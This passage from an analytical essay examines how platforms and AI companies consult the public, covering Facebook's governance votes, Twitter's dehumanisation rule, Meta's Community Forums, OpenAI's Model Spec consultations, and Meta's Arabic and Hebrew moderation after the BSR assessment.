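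Dvoskin would give civil society groups a larger part in that choice, with the Board as an intermediary between them and Meta. The process should make clear whose views lost, rather than aim for consensus, so that those people can challenge the result later. For example, a gay rights group that failed to win an exception for quoted slurs would know why and could return with better evidence.

Douek and Dvoskin have different tests for the Board. Douek holds that a process earns its authority by achieving something worthwhile, so wider consultation would add little unless it improved moderation. Dvoskin argues that people have a claim to contest the rules that govern them, and lower error rates alone would not satisfy that claim. The Board's current comment process does poorly on both tests. Most decisions do not explain what the comments changed, and nobody has measured whether cases with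 more or better comments lead to fewer mistakes.

Douek's evidence for the Board's perceived legitimacy is that journalists, scholars, politicians and campaigners now take it seriously. This is reasonable evidence of its standing among people who follow content moderation professionally, but it does not show what ordinary users think. The survey experiments on juries and expert panels included no questions about the Board. The Board never takes up hundreds of thousands of appeals, and its procedures may not reassure the users who filed them.

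Dvoskin recognises that greater participation would bring its own problems. Many civil society groups depend on outside funding and cannot answer every call for comments. Meta could steer consultations by choosing the topics and whom to invite. It also has more reason to please groups in its most valuable markets, or close to powerful regulators, than groups in the Global South.

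## Records of what companies did after consulting the public

Public comments on Oversight Board cases go to the Board rather than directly to Meta, but companies have also consulted the public directly about their rules. Several of these consultations left a record of the question, the answers and what the company did next. Outsiders can therefore check whether the company did what participants wanted, though it is harder to tell whether it did so because of them.

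### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and many users took this as a claim to permanent rights over their content. After protests it restored the old terms, drafted two new documents and, in April, asked all its users to choose between the old and new texts. Facebook wrote the question and decided that the result would be binding only if 30% of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

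Facebook then had about 200 million active users, so the 30% threshold required 60 million votes. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that it got a little over 600,000. Most voters favoured the new documents, and Facebook adopted them although it did not have to. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that the company also talked of lowering the threshold, but it was still 30% when Facebook held two more votes in 2012. Both times, most voters wanted to keep the existing rules. In the June vote, about 297,883 of 342,632 voters did, by Facebook's count in Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

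| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Voters' choice | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | 60 million | New documents | Adopted the new documents |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million | Existing documents (87%) | Adopted the new documents |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | 300 million | Existing documents (88%) | Adopted the new documents |

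One of the changes put to users in the December vote would end their power to approve or reject policies, according to *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). More than 20,000 comments on the proposal triggered the vote, according to The Daily Dot. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reports 589,141 votes for the existing documents and 79,731 for the changes. The result would have bound Facebook only if about 450 times as many people had voted. Facebook adopted the changes and held no more votes under the old system.

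Facebook had a reasonable case for not being bound by the vote. The voters were self-selected, made up less than 0.1% of users, and may have cared far more about the rules than everyone else did. But Facebook's quorum let the company's proposal through when turnout was low, so not voting in effect counted as a vote for Facebook. A quorum in a referendum usually protects existing law from a small minority by leaving it unchanged when turnout is low. If Facebook doubted that the 668,872 voters represented its users, it could have put the same question to a random sample. A sample of a thousand people, if most of them answered, would have shown what all users thought to within about three percentage points, which a vote by volunteers cannot do.

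Researchers quoted by ITPro called the first vote "democracy theatre" before it was over. That was not strictly accurate, because 60 million voters could have overruled the company. By 2012, users could do so in theory but not in practice. The votes functioned as consultation, although they resembled what Arnstein's ladder calls delegated power.

Written comments seem to have achieved slightly more. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, which announced the December result for Facebook, Schrage (2012) said the seven-day comment period and talks with regulators had led to several clarifications, including new language about sharing information with affiliated companies. These clarifications changed the policy, but regulators may have asked for the same changes, and Facebook still ended voting.

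### Twitter's rule on dehumanising speech

In September 2018 Twitter invited public comments on a draft rule that forbade users to dehumanise anyone for belonging to an "identifiable group", for instance by comparing the group to animals or viruses. The draft defined these groups broadly, by characteristics including race, sexual orientation, religion, disability, occupation and political beliefs. Twitter chose the topic and wrote the text itself, and it promised only to feed the responses into its usual internal process. Within two weeks it received more than 8,000 responses from people in over 30 countries.

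Twitter reported that respondents wanted clearer wording and more consistent enforcement, and that many thought the draft covered too much. Some wanted to be able to denounce hate groups in any terms, and others wanted to be able to call their friends and fellow fans "kittens" or "monsters".

The rule Twitter adopted in July 2019 was much narrower than the draft. It covered dehumanising language about religious groups only. Twitter added age, disability and disease in March 2020, and race, ethnicity and national origin that December.

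The text moved in the direction that respondents had asked for, but their comments explain only part of the move. Wanting to insult hate groups and political opponents is a reason to take political beliefs off the list, but not race or sexual orientation. Twitter said that before covering more groups it had to work out several other problems, including how to protect conversations within marginalised groups that use reclaimed terms. The draft covered gay people but the first final version did not, and the delay was partly meant to avoid deleting posts by people like the man who shared the screenshot of a slur. Commenters may have alerted Twitter to this risk, or its own staff and advisers may have known about it already. Outsiders cannot tell which, or how many responses came from members of the groups on the list, because Twitter published the themes of the responses but not the responses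 themselves.

Comparing the two versions of the rule also doesn't show whether the narrower one led to fewer wrongful removals. To find out, Twitter could have had reviewers apply both versions to the same few thousand posts and counted the differences for each group.

### Meta's Community Forums

Voting and commenting collect opinions that people already hold. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, distinguish them from deliberative exercises, in which participants discuss a question and give each other reasons. Their examples of deliberation include Meta's citizen assemblies. The largest of these were the Community Forums, which Meta ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

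In the first forum, in December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality, particularly how far companies like Meta should intervene in members-only spaces. In the second, in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States gave their views on how AI chatbots should behave. Meta chose both subjects. The organisers recruited samples meant to reflect the wider population, so they gave no priority in the first forum to people who had suffered harassment in virtual reality.

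Both forums used deliberative polling, in which participants answer a survey, read briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the same survey again. The main result is the change between the two surveys, ideally compared with the change in a control group that did not deliberate. Participants changed their views on many of the proposals. By the end of the second forum, majorities accepted chatbots that draw on past conversations or behave in human-like ways, as long as users know.

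Meta committed to considering the results but not to adopting them. No one appears to have publicly linked a specific product or policy change to either forum.

A forum can change participants' opinions without changing how a platform behaves. Suppose that support for recording conversations in virtual reality, so that moderators can check complaints, rises from 50% to 65% during a forum and stays at 50% in the control group. This is good evidence that the discussion changed people's minds, but the platform would still have the same rules and moderators the next day. For harassment to fall, Meta would have to accept the proposal, build the recording tool and train reviewers to use it, and the recordings would have to help them make better decisions.

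The shift also does not spread to other users. Nearly all of them missed the discussion and presumably still share the control group's views. If Meta started recording conversations because 65% of informed participants approved, it would be imposing the policy on a public that was evenly split. The survey experiments on juries suggest that some users might accept the policy if they learned that a representative group had considered it carefully, but Meta would have to tell users about the group and then ask whether they accept the policy.

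### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how it turned public input into rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In January 2024 the company announced a Collective Alignment team that would, in the words of Silicon Republic, "crowdsource public opinion" on its models' behaviour and implement suggestions. A year later, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) stated that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had directly informed some changes to the document. It did not identify those changes, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

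OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) is more specific. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They varied in age, education and use of AI, but they all had to read English, and OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria biased the selection. They were not a representative sample of the world's population, and OpenAI did not choose them because a rule affected them.

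Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each saw 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their rankings. They also rated ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, then ranked the same answers according to its interpretation of the Spec. Differences between its rankings and the participants' gave OpenAI possible reasons to change the Spec.

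On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI concludes that the public largely agrees with the Spec, but the 80% agreement rate is not strong enough evidence for that. The rate probably counts pairs of answers, in which case two random rankings would agree half the time, and 80% is only three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. As OpenAI points out, the model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Having the model rank the answers without seeing the Spec would help test this. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be very weak evidence that participants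 agreed with the Spec itself.

The requests in *CoVal*, a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, covered twelve principles already in the Spec, such as "Express uncertainty" and "Don't respond with erotica or gore" (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants could therefore show that they disliked an existing principle, but had little chance to show that one was missing.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported each one. The automated method missed that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it. Nobody asked the participants whether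 the final proposals were what they had meant.

The proposals then went through internal review. LLMBase summarised some of the decisions.

| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Room for political discussion | Clarified the Spec | The old text was ambiguous about what was allowed |
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
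| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product development |

The refusal shows a limit of this method, in which people judged one conversation at a time. A participant who sees a single request for a speech aimed at rural voters may reasonably think it harmless. The danger comes from a system that writes a different speech for each of a million voters, which participants never saw. OpenAI therefore had good grounds to look beyond the rankings here. But its researchers designed the exercise this way, and they could have explained the risk and asked again. Because they didn't, nobody knows whether the public disagrees with OpenAI on this point or had not thought about it.

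OpenAI also warned that public input was less likely to change rules at the higher levels of the Spec. No user or developer can override the highest-level rules, while the lowest-level ones are defaults that a request or even a hint can override. The public therefore had the best chance of changing settings that individual users can often change themselves. Defaults still matter because many people never change them, but a minority with a serious complaint is more likely to need a change to a fixed rule.

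### Whether the changes lasted and reached the models

In August 2025 OpenAI promised that the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated 27 October, requires a supportive, safety-minded answer when the context strongly suggests that a user's life is at risk, even if the user never mentions suicide. One example is a remark that everyone might be better off if the user went away for good. This requirement matches what the researcher had inferred from participants' answers. It belongs to the level of rules that nobody can override, where public input was supposed to have the least influence.

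However, it is not clear that the participants caused this change. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI the day before it published the August results, and the company had strong reasons to tighten this rule whatever the survey showed. Its reviewers also weighed participants' preferences alongside changes that were already under way. A draft of the rule from early 2025 would help separate these causes.

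A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of 29 October 2026, announced a version of the Spec completely rearranged around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with its predecessor and found many passages reworded or moved but much the same philosophy, with the absolute prohibitions and the order of authority basically intact. The changes adopted in 2025 have therefore probably survived in substance. Confirming this would require tracing each change through the rewording, because the Spec does not record where its provisions came from. With Mushkani's proposed ledger of contributions, readers could look this up.

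The revision also shows that a company can easily remove material it once consulted the public about. OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and Mowshowitz objects that this guidance included instructions to be curious and to love humanity, which are more than matters of style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. Nothing obliges the company to consult the public again before dropping a public contribution.

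Even a provision that stays in the Model Spec may not change how the models behave. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), relays OpenAI's statement that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, had explained why such gaps arise. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and a model that gives the right answers in training may behave differently in new situations.

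With that post, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Newer models complied better than older ones, partly because the tests applied newer rules to older models. OpenAI grouped the results by section of the Spec, so readers cannot separately see compliance with the few provisions that the consultation may have changed.

Hitzig and colleagues took a different approach and compared models with the participants' own criteria. Their full set contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets:

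points = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated the criterion

Ratings run from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and the total is divided by the highest total any answer could achieve. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that a participant wrote is worth at most 10 points, because only its author rated it. It is statistically sound to trust an average of 16 ratings more than a single one. But participants' criteria received only one rating each because the researchers did not show participants each other's criteria, and this gives the researchers' own suggestions an advantage over the public's.

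A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request, which removes most of the disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it leaves out both one participant's wish for Islamic context and another's wish for no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

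They then scored five models from the GPT-5 family. The models typically met about two of the four criteria in the short version, and those that reasoned at length before answering did better than those that replied immediately. One request came from a parent who wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Both kinds of model kept a neutral tone, but only the one that reasoned first encouraged the parent to express unconditional love, which participants had asked for. It is unknown whether gay participants had asked for it.

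These scores predict people's preferences only moderately well. In a test with 982 people, a given person preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about three-quarters of the pairs.

The five models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released before it adopted the changes, and GPT-5.2, which came out after the October 2025 Spec. Comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the consultation, because they differ in many other ways. A proper test would require training two copies of one model, one on the old wording and one on the new, and comparing their answers to requests that the changed wording covers. OpenAI could do this for every provision it credits to the public.

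### One public principle in Anthropic's models

Anthropic's experiment with a constitution written by the public produced a research model, but the company did not commit to using the result in its products. When it released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution, a principle encouraging respect for disability rights.

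Anthropic's use of public input is easier to trace than anything OpenAI has credited to its participants, because Anthropic named the principle it added, the principle's source and the models trained on it. The choice was also sensible, because the model trained on the public's principles had shown a particularly large reduction in bias on questions about disability. But the public list contained dozens of ideas that were not in Anthropic's own constitution, and Anthropic's staff decided which of them to keep. Anthropic also reported less social bias in Claude 3 than in its earlier models, but it had changed so much else that the improvement cannot be attributed to one added principle.

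In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document in continuous prose. Its staff wrote the new constitution, and the company named outside experts and earlier versions of Claude as sources of feedback, but no new sample of the public. Mowshowitz says the document emphasizes character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules of action. This approach makes the public's contribution harder to trace. Readers could check whether the disability principle was still in a numbered list, but in a long discussion of good character it is difficult to tell whether the same idea has disappeared or survives as part of a broader concern for fairness.

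### Who controls the agenda

In nearly all of these exercises, the company chose the question and kept the final decision. Facebook's votes are the only possible exception, and turnout never came close to the threshold the company had set. Cohen and Suzor argue that orderly consultation tends to work like this even when the organisers are sincere. AI companies say they want to serve the public interest, but people disagree about what that is, and they still disagree after a panel reaches a consensus. People outside the company therefore need ways to challenge its decisions, including on subjects it would rather not discuss.

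A company that consults the public may leave out contentious matters, intentionally or not, and favour the options that disturb its business least. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews in which people working in AI described public involvement as fast and narrow, with outsiders giving input on a particular feature long after someone else had decided which problem to solve. They also warn that seeking consensus can hide that somebody lost. If decisions are made by vote, a form of harassment that only a small minority experiences may never get the majority's attention.

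Cohen and Suzor propose three conditions for effective challenge: people must be able to organise, the company must not hold all the power over a decision, and outsiders need information from sources other than the company. Facebook's votes did not meet the second condition, because the company wrote the proposals, set the quorum and decided what to do when turnout fell short. An outside auditor checked only the count. OpenAI has partly met the third condition by publishing its participants' responses, which lets other researchers look for disagreements that the company overlooked. But OpenAI decided which popular proposals to adopt in a private internal review.

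In a March 2026 account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that publishing the document lets anyone tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake, and criticise it on that basis. A written rule also forces the company to make its changes openly. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to feedback forms, published criticism and organised public input. Staff from across the company give final approval because, in OpenAI's view, no one person can grasp all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences.

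This is a good argument for keeping the final decision inside the company, or at least for not giving it to 1,000 people who have each looked at no more than 20 conversations. Someone has to weigh what the public wants against risks that participants could not see, as with tailored political messages. It is a much weaker argument for letting the company control the agenda, because knowing how models fail does not make its staff better judges of which questions the public should discuss. OpenAI could keep its veto and still let participants choose some of the test requests, show them the proposed wording before adopting it, and reserve places for the people most affected by a particular rule.

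Cohen and Suzor would probably welcome these changes but still find them insufficient, because the company would still judge objections to its own rules. They also don't want all opposition to go through official channels, since companies can use those channels to co-opt and subdue their critics. Facebook's experience partly supports this suspicion. Uninvited protests in February 2009 made the company withdraw its new terms within days, but it went ahead with its proposals after both later votes, even though nearly nine in ten voters rejected them.

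## Case reports of civil society groups reporting moderation failures

Facebook's users forced it to withdraw its terms in 2009 because so many of them were angry. Civil society groups have fewer members, but they can often show a company exactly what its moderation system got wrong. Anyone can then ask what the company changed, whether the error became rarer and whether the improvement lasted, but companies usually answer only the first question.

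On 11 May 2021, Meta received reports that it was hiding posts with the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results. The Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem is one of the holiest sites in Islam, and Israeli police had entered it during prayers four days earlier. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that later investigated, found that a contractor's employee had added the hashtag to a blocklist after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included an armed group called the Al Aqsa Brigade. Meta explained the error the next day and later required its own specialists to approve such additions. Meta (2023) said it knew of no comparable error since, but its statement is the only evidence that the fix lasted.

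Most complaints from that month were harder to trace to a cause. Protests against the eviction of Palestinian families from the East Jerusalem neighbourhood of Sheikh Jarrah had grown into fighting between Israel and Hamas. On 7 May, 30 rights groups accused social media companies of systematically silencing people who documented the evictions. A week later, civil society groups began writing to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech, antisemitic posts, and posts that contributed to violence on all sides. Meta then commissioned BSR to assess its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, as its Oversight Board also recommended.

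### What the assessment found

BSR worked from September 2021 to April 2022 and published its findings in September 2022. It interviewed Meta's staff and a range of affected people and organisations in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, and examined internal data and individual cases. The affected people gave evidence, but they were not a representative sample and did not decide what Meta should do.

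| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Over-enforcement | Greater, per user | Also occurred |
| Under-enforcement | Occurred, including incitement against Israelis | Greater |
| Hostile speech classifier | In use, but probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic | None that worked |
| Human reviewers | May not have known the dialect of the post | Knew the language and context, but some had just left |

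The causes reinforced one another. If Meta sent a Palestinian post to a reviewer who spoke a different dialect, the reviewer might misread and remove it. That decision then became training data, so the classifier could learn to repeat the mistake. Each wrongful removal could also add a "strike" to the user's account, which made the account harder to find or its posts less visible. The strike remained unless the user appealed. Meanwhile, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on the busiest days.

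The written rules contributed too. Meta banned praise of groups on its list of "dangerous organisations", which drew heavily on US terrorist designations. The list included Hamas, which governed Gaza, and the rule made no exception for praising something Hamas did as a government. Palestinians were therefore more likely than Israelis to break the rule while discussing ordinary politics, and the penalties were especially severe.

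BSR found unintentional bias in Meta policies that looked neutral but affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It found no sign that Meta had intended to harm any group.

The comparison between languages is imprecise. BSR adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but it had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. If each Arabic speaker had written three times as many posts about the fighting as each Hebrew speaker, a system equally accurate in both languages would have made three times as many mistakes per Arabic speaker. Meta also had no measure of under-enforcement, so BSR inferred that Hebrew posts were under-enforced from interviews and internal material. The evidence about causes is stronger than the evidence about rates, since Meta had software to detect hostile posts in Arabic but none that worked in Hebrew.

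### What Meta changed and how it kept count

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) agreed to implement ten and partly implement four, said it would assess the feasibility of six, and declined one, which was to fund research on counterterrorism law. Readers can follow the main recommendations through Meta's later updates.

| Problem | Meta's change | Published evidence about errors |
|---|---|---|
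| No working Hebrew classifier | Launched one by September 2022 | None |
| Ban on "praise" too broad | Replaced it with a ban on "glorification", announced in January 2024 | None |
| Arabic posts sent to reviewers who did not know the dialect | Began prioritising posts for suitable reviewers in November 2024 | Meta "expects" fewer errors |
| No count of hate speech by target group | Explored options, then dropped the work | Not applicable |
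| No figures on government requests to remove posts | Still building the reporting system in 2025 | Not applicable |

In 2022 Meta listed hiring people who knew more Arabic dialects among several options it was testing, but it did not firmly promise to hire more Arabic reviewers. In its next-to-last update, Meta (2024) reported that after October 2023 it had increased its moderation resources for Hebrew and improved the routing of Arabic posts. The update did not give staff numbers for either language.

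In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, which is generous. Meta had agreed to carry out three of the 16 only in part, and its definition of "complete" covers partial implementation. Four more were already in place when BSR published. Several others required only a review or assessment, so Meta could complete them whatever it concluded. For example, BSR had asked whether the rule on dangerous organisations should cover only support and representation. Meta consulted more than 100 outside experts, marked the recommendation complete in 2023, and kept a narrower ban on praise under another name.

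The narrower ban was still a real policy change. Meta also stopped giving strikes for some unclear references and allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. 7amleh (2023), a Palestinian digital-rights group that had complained for years, welcomed the overhaul of the rule and the new Hebrew classifier, and urged Meta to complete the remaining changes.

Twelve organisations, including 7amleh, were more critical in October 2024. In a joint letter published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), they acknowledged important improvements but said that Meta still removed too much Palestinian content and left up too much incitement in Hebrew. They asked for the Hebrew classifier's precision and its recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags). Both figures matter, because a classifier that flags ten posts, all correctly, has perfect precision but a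 recall of only 1% if 1,000 posts broke the rules. Meta's final update, a year later, contained neither figure.

### Who deserves credit for the changes

BSR's assessment advised Meta to "continue work" on Hebrew classifiers and to "continue establishing" ways to route Arabic by dialect, so both projects had begun before BSR published and were not its idea. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*, Meta nevertheless describes its Hebrew classifier as one of the steps it took because of BSR's recommendations. The assessment may have sped up the projects or protected their budgets.

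The assessment is also hard to separate from the complaints that led to it. Digital and human rights groups had been calling for an independent review for years, according to a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022). Meta says it was already planning one when the Oversight Board recommended it in September 2021. Employees and users had also put pressure on the company. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, recount that more than 170 employees asked Facebook to address perceived bias, and that a campaign of one-star reviews cut the app's rating in Google's store from 4.0 to 2.3 in under a month. In October 2021, while BSR was working on the assessment, reporters published leaked documents about gaps in moderation in Arabic and other languages. Facebook responded that it still had "more work to do" on Arabic, as quoted in MPR News' *Facebook's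 language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021).

All of these people wanted roughly the same thing at roughly the same time, so the timing of a change cannot show which of them caused it. Its content is sometimes more informative. If a group supplies a detail nobody else has, such as the meaning of a phrase in one dialect, and that detail then appears in the guidance for reviewers, the group probably caused the change. Meta did not publish that guidance, although BSR recommended publishing key parts of it.

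### What happened after October 2023

The war that began with Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 tested the changes Meta had made by then, including its Hebrew classifier. Meta had not yet narrowed its rule on praise or begun routing content by dialect, so any moderation failures that autumn are not evidence that those two measures failed.

Meta responded to the surge in violent content mainly by lowering the confidence its software needed before it acted on a comment. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Meta had previously acted when the software was 80% confident that a comment broke the rules. It cut this threshold to 40% in the region, then to 25% in the Palestinian territories when offensive comments kept coming from there. Meta would then have acted on a harmless comment scored at 30% in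 the West Bank but not in Israel.

Meta's spokesperson said that Palestinian users posted more comments that broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. This aim is coherent, but it equalises only the share of rule-breaking comments that the software misses. If the software was less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, as BSR thought likely, matching other regions on that measure would have meant wrongly hiding more harmless Palestinian comments. Some of Meta's Muslim employees were furious, and one wrote that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed".

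Meta also lowered the threshold for removing violent and graphic images in posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, according to an Oversight Board decision reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law. Meta tried to limit the harm by withholding strikes against users' accounts for some automatic removals. But the Board found that Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December. One post Meta removed was a video of the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Software removed the video and rejected the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage.

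Meta could change a threshold within days and cancel out the benefit of better classifiers or well-matched teams of reviewers, which take years to develop. No recommendation had asked it to consult anyone before changing a threshold. BSR had recommended a structure for measuring over- and under-enforcement during a crisis. Meta replied that it already had one, but published no measurements from it.

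The largest collection of complaints came from Human Rights Watch, which asked people around the world, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, to report any suppression of posts about Israel or Palestine. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports. It excluded those that lacked evidence, were off topic or might have contained incitement, and judged the remaining 1,050 to be wrongful restrictions on Facebook and Instagram. All but one concerned support for Palestinians.

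That ratio is very weak evidence of the relative risk to each side, because people chose whether to report, and supporters of Palestinians may have been more likely to hear the appeal or trust the organisation. Human Rights Watch warns that the cases do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. It still calls the censorship "systemic", which the cases support only in the sense that the same mistakes recurred. For example, more than 300 people showed that they had been unable to appeal, and Instagram removed pictures of dead, fully clothed Palestinians as nudity.

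Most of the posts were in English, and Meta most often cited its rule against spam, including for comments such as "Ceasefire Now". Human Rights Watch treats the cases as proof that Meta broke its promises. It has a good argument on transparency and appeals, but many of the errors were of a kind that the main technical recommendations did not address. Neither a Hebrew classifier nor a reviewer who understood Palestinian Arabic could have stopped a spam filter from removing an English comment.

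The Intercept (2023) reported in November that Facebook had approved test advertisements in which 7amleh had deliberately included calls for violence against Palestinians. It was unclear whether Facebook used its Hebrew classifier to screen advertisements. The test shows that violent Hebrew text could pass Facebook's advertisement review, but it does not measure how often the classifier caught such text in ordinary posts.

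### Arabic speakers judge removed posts

Magdy and colleagues tried to measure how many removals were wrong by asking other Arabic speakers. In May 2021 they published a form for Facebook users to submit posts the company had removed. One of the researchers shared it with about 10,000 followers, and others passed it on. Of 588 responses, 448 contained enough detail to use. About 82% of the posts concerned the conflict, and half of those were about Palestinian armed groups, their leaders or "the resistance".

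The researchers then hired 106 annotators from Arab countries, who did not know that the posts came from Facebook or that anyone had removed them. Ten annotators judged each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules and then said whether they would personally remove it. To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of these wrong.

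| | Judged by Facebook's rules | Judged by personal opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments in favour of keeping the post | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Posts that at least 7 of 10 would keep | 53% | 62% |
| Posts that at least 7 of 10 would remove | 33% | 16% |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.522 | 0.366 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators agreed more when they applied written rules than when they gave their own opinions. This supports the suspicion that simulations without a rulebook, like Chen and Lee's, exaggerate how much reviewers would differ in practice. But even with rules, agreement was only moderate.

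Respondents chose to submit posts that Facebook had removed, so the 59% figure cannot be taken as the error rate for all of Facebook's Arabic removals. They were angry about the removals, and 93% considered Facebook "highly biased". Someone who accepted that their post broke the rules had little reason to fill in the form. The sample also contains no posts that Facebook left up, so it cannot show under-enforcement. Only 4% of the responses came from Palestine, compared with 44% from Egypt, so the study represents Arabic speakers better than it represents Palestinians.

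Some of the disagreement was probably about the rule itself. Annotators generally saw no violation in a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the late founder of Hamas. Their summary of the rules banned praise of people engaged in terrorism, but it apparently did not list the people Facebook put in that category. Facebook may have applied its rule correctly to a man whom many of the annotators did not regard as a terrorist. A better reviewer would not resolve that dispute, because somebody still has to decide who belongs on the list.

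Still, the annotators did not simply defend their own side. They mostly agreed with Facebook about posts that attacked Jews, Indians or atheists, and they sometimes found violations in posts they would have kept. In 28% of the posts, none of the ten annotators could find any violation. Users had appealed about two-thirds of the removals, roughly 300, and won only 16 times. Even allowing for the skewed sample, a system that worked well would have corrected more of its mistakes.

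Although the study appeared in 2025, the annotators worked in November 2021, before BSR finished its review. The study is therefore best read as describing the system that BSR examined. Researchers could now repeat it with posts removed since Meta began routing Arabic by dialect. A random sample from Meta's own records would be far better than volunteers' posts, as Magdy and colleagues point out, but only Meta can supply one.

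### The Trusted Partner channel

Meta also learns about errors through its Trusted Partner programme, which gives selected civil society groups a special channel for reporting dangerous posts and wrongful removals. These groups often know the local language and politics, and in principle their reports can get a post restored or save someone's life within hours.

Internews, a media-development organisation and itself a partner, reviewed Meta's partner programme in *Safety at Stake* (2023), drawing on the experience of 24 partners. Many described waiting weeks or months for replies, even to urgent reports. Partners in Ukraine generally heard back within 72 hours, while reports about the war in Ethiopia could go unanswered for months. Meta objected that such a small group did not give a full picture of the programme. Meta may be right, but it could settle the matter by publishing its response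 times for each country.

BSR had already recommended more staff for the channel in 2022. A year later Meta said it could add partners only if it had enough people to handle their reports. It reviewed the programme at the end of 2023, asked partners how to improve it, clarified what the channel was for and gave them better reporting tools. In December 2025 it said the work was complete and responses had become faster. It gave no response times, so nobody can compare the present service with the one Internews described. Meta says the programme continues and that it will add partners in the region as needed.

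Governments also have a channel for requesting removals, and it seems to work well for them. Human Rights Watch cites media reports that Israel's Cyber Unit sent platforms 9,500 removal requests in the first weeks of the war, about 60% of them to Meta, and that an Israeli official put the platforms' compliance at 94%. Meta promised in 2021 to publish figures on such requests but had not done so by its final update. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how many of the removals that Palestinian groups complained about began with a government request.

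### The civil rights audit and hate speech in the United States

Attribution is no easier in the United States, where civil rights groups and members of Congress pressed Facebook into an audit in 2018. Laura Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office, led it for two years and consulted civil rights organisations throughout. The clearest policy change came in March 2019, when Facebook extended its ban on white supremacy to white nationalism and white separatism. The auditors then criticised the new rule as too narrow because it applied only when people used those terms. In their final report, in July 2020, they called some of Facebook's other decisions serious setbacks for civil rights.

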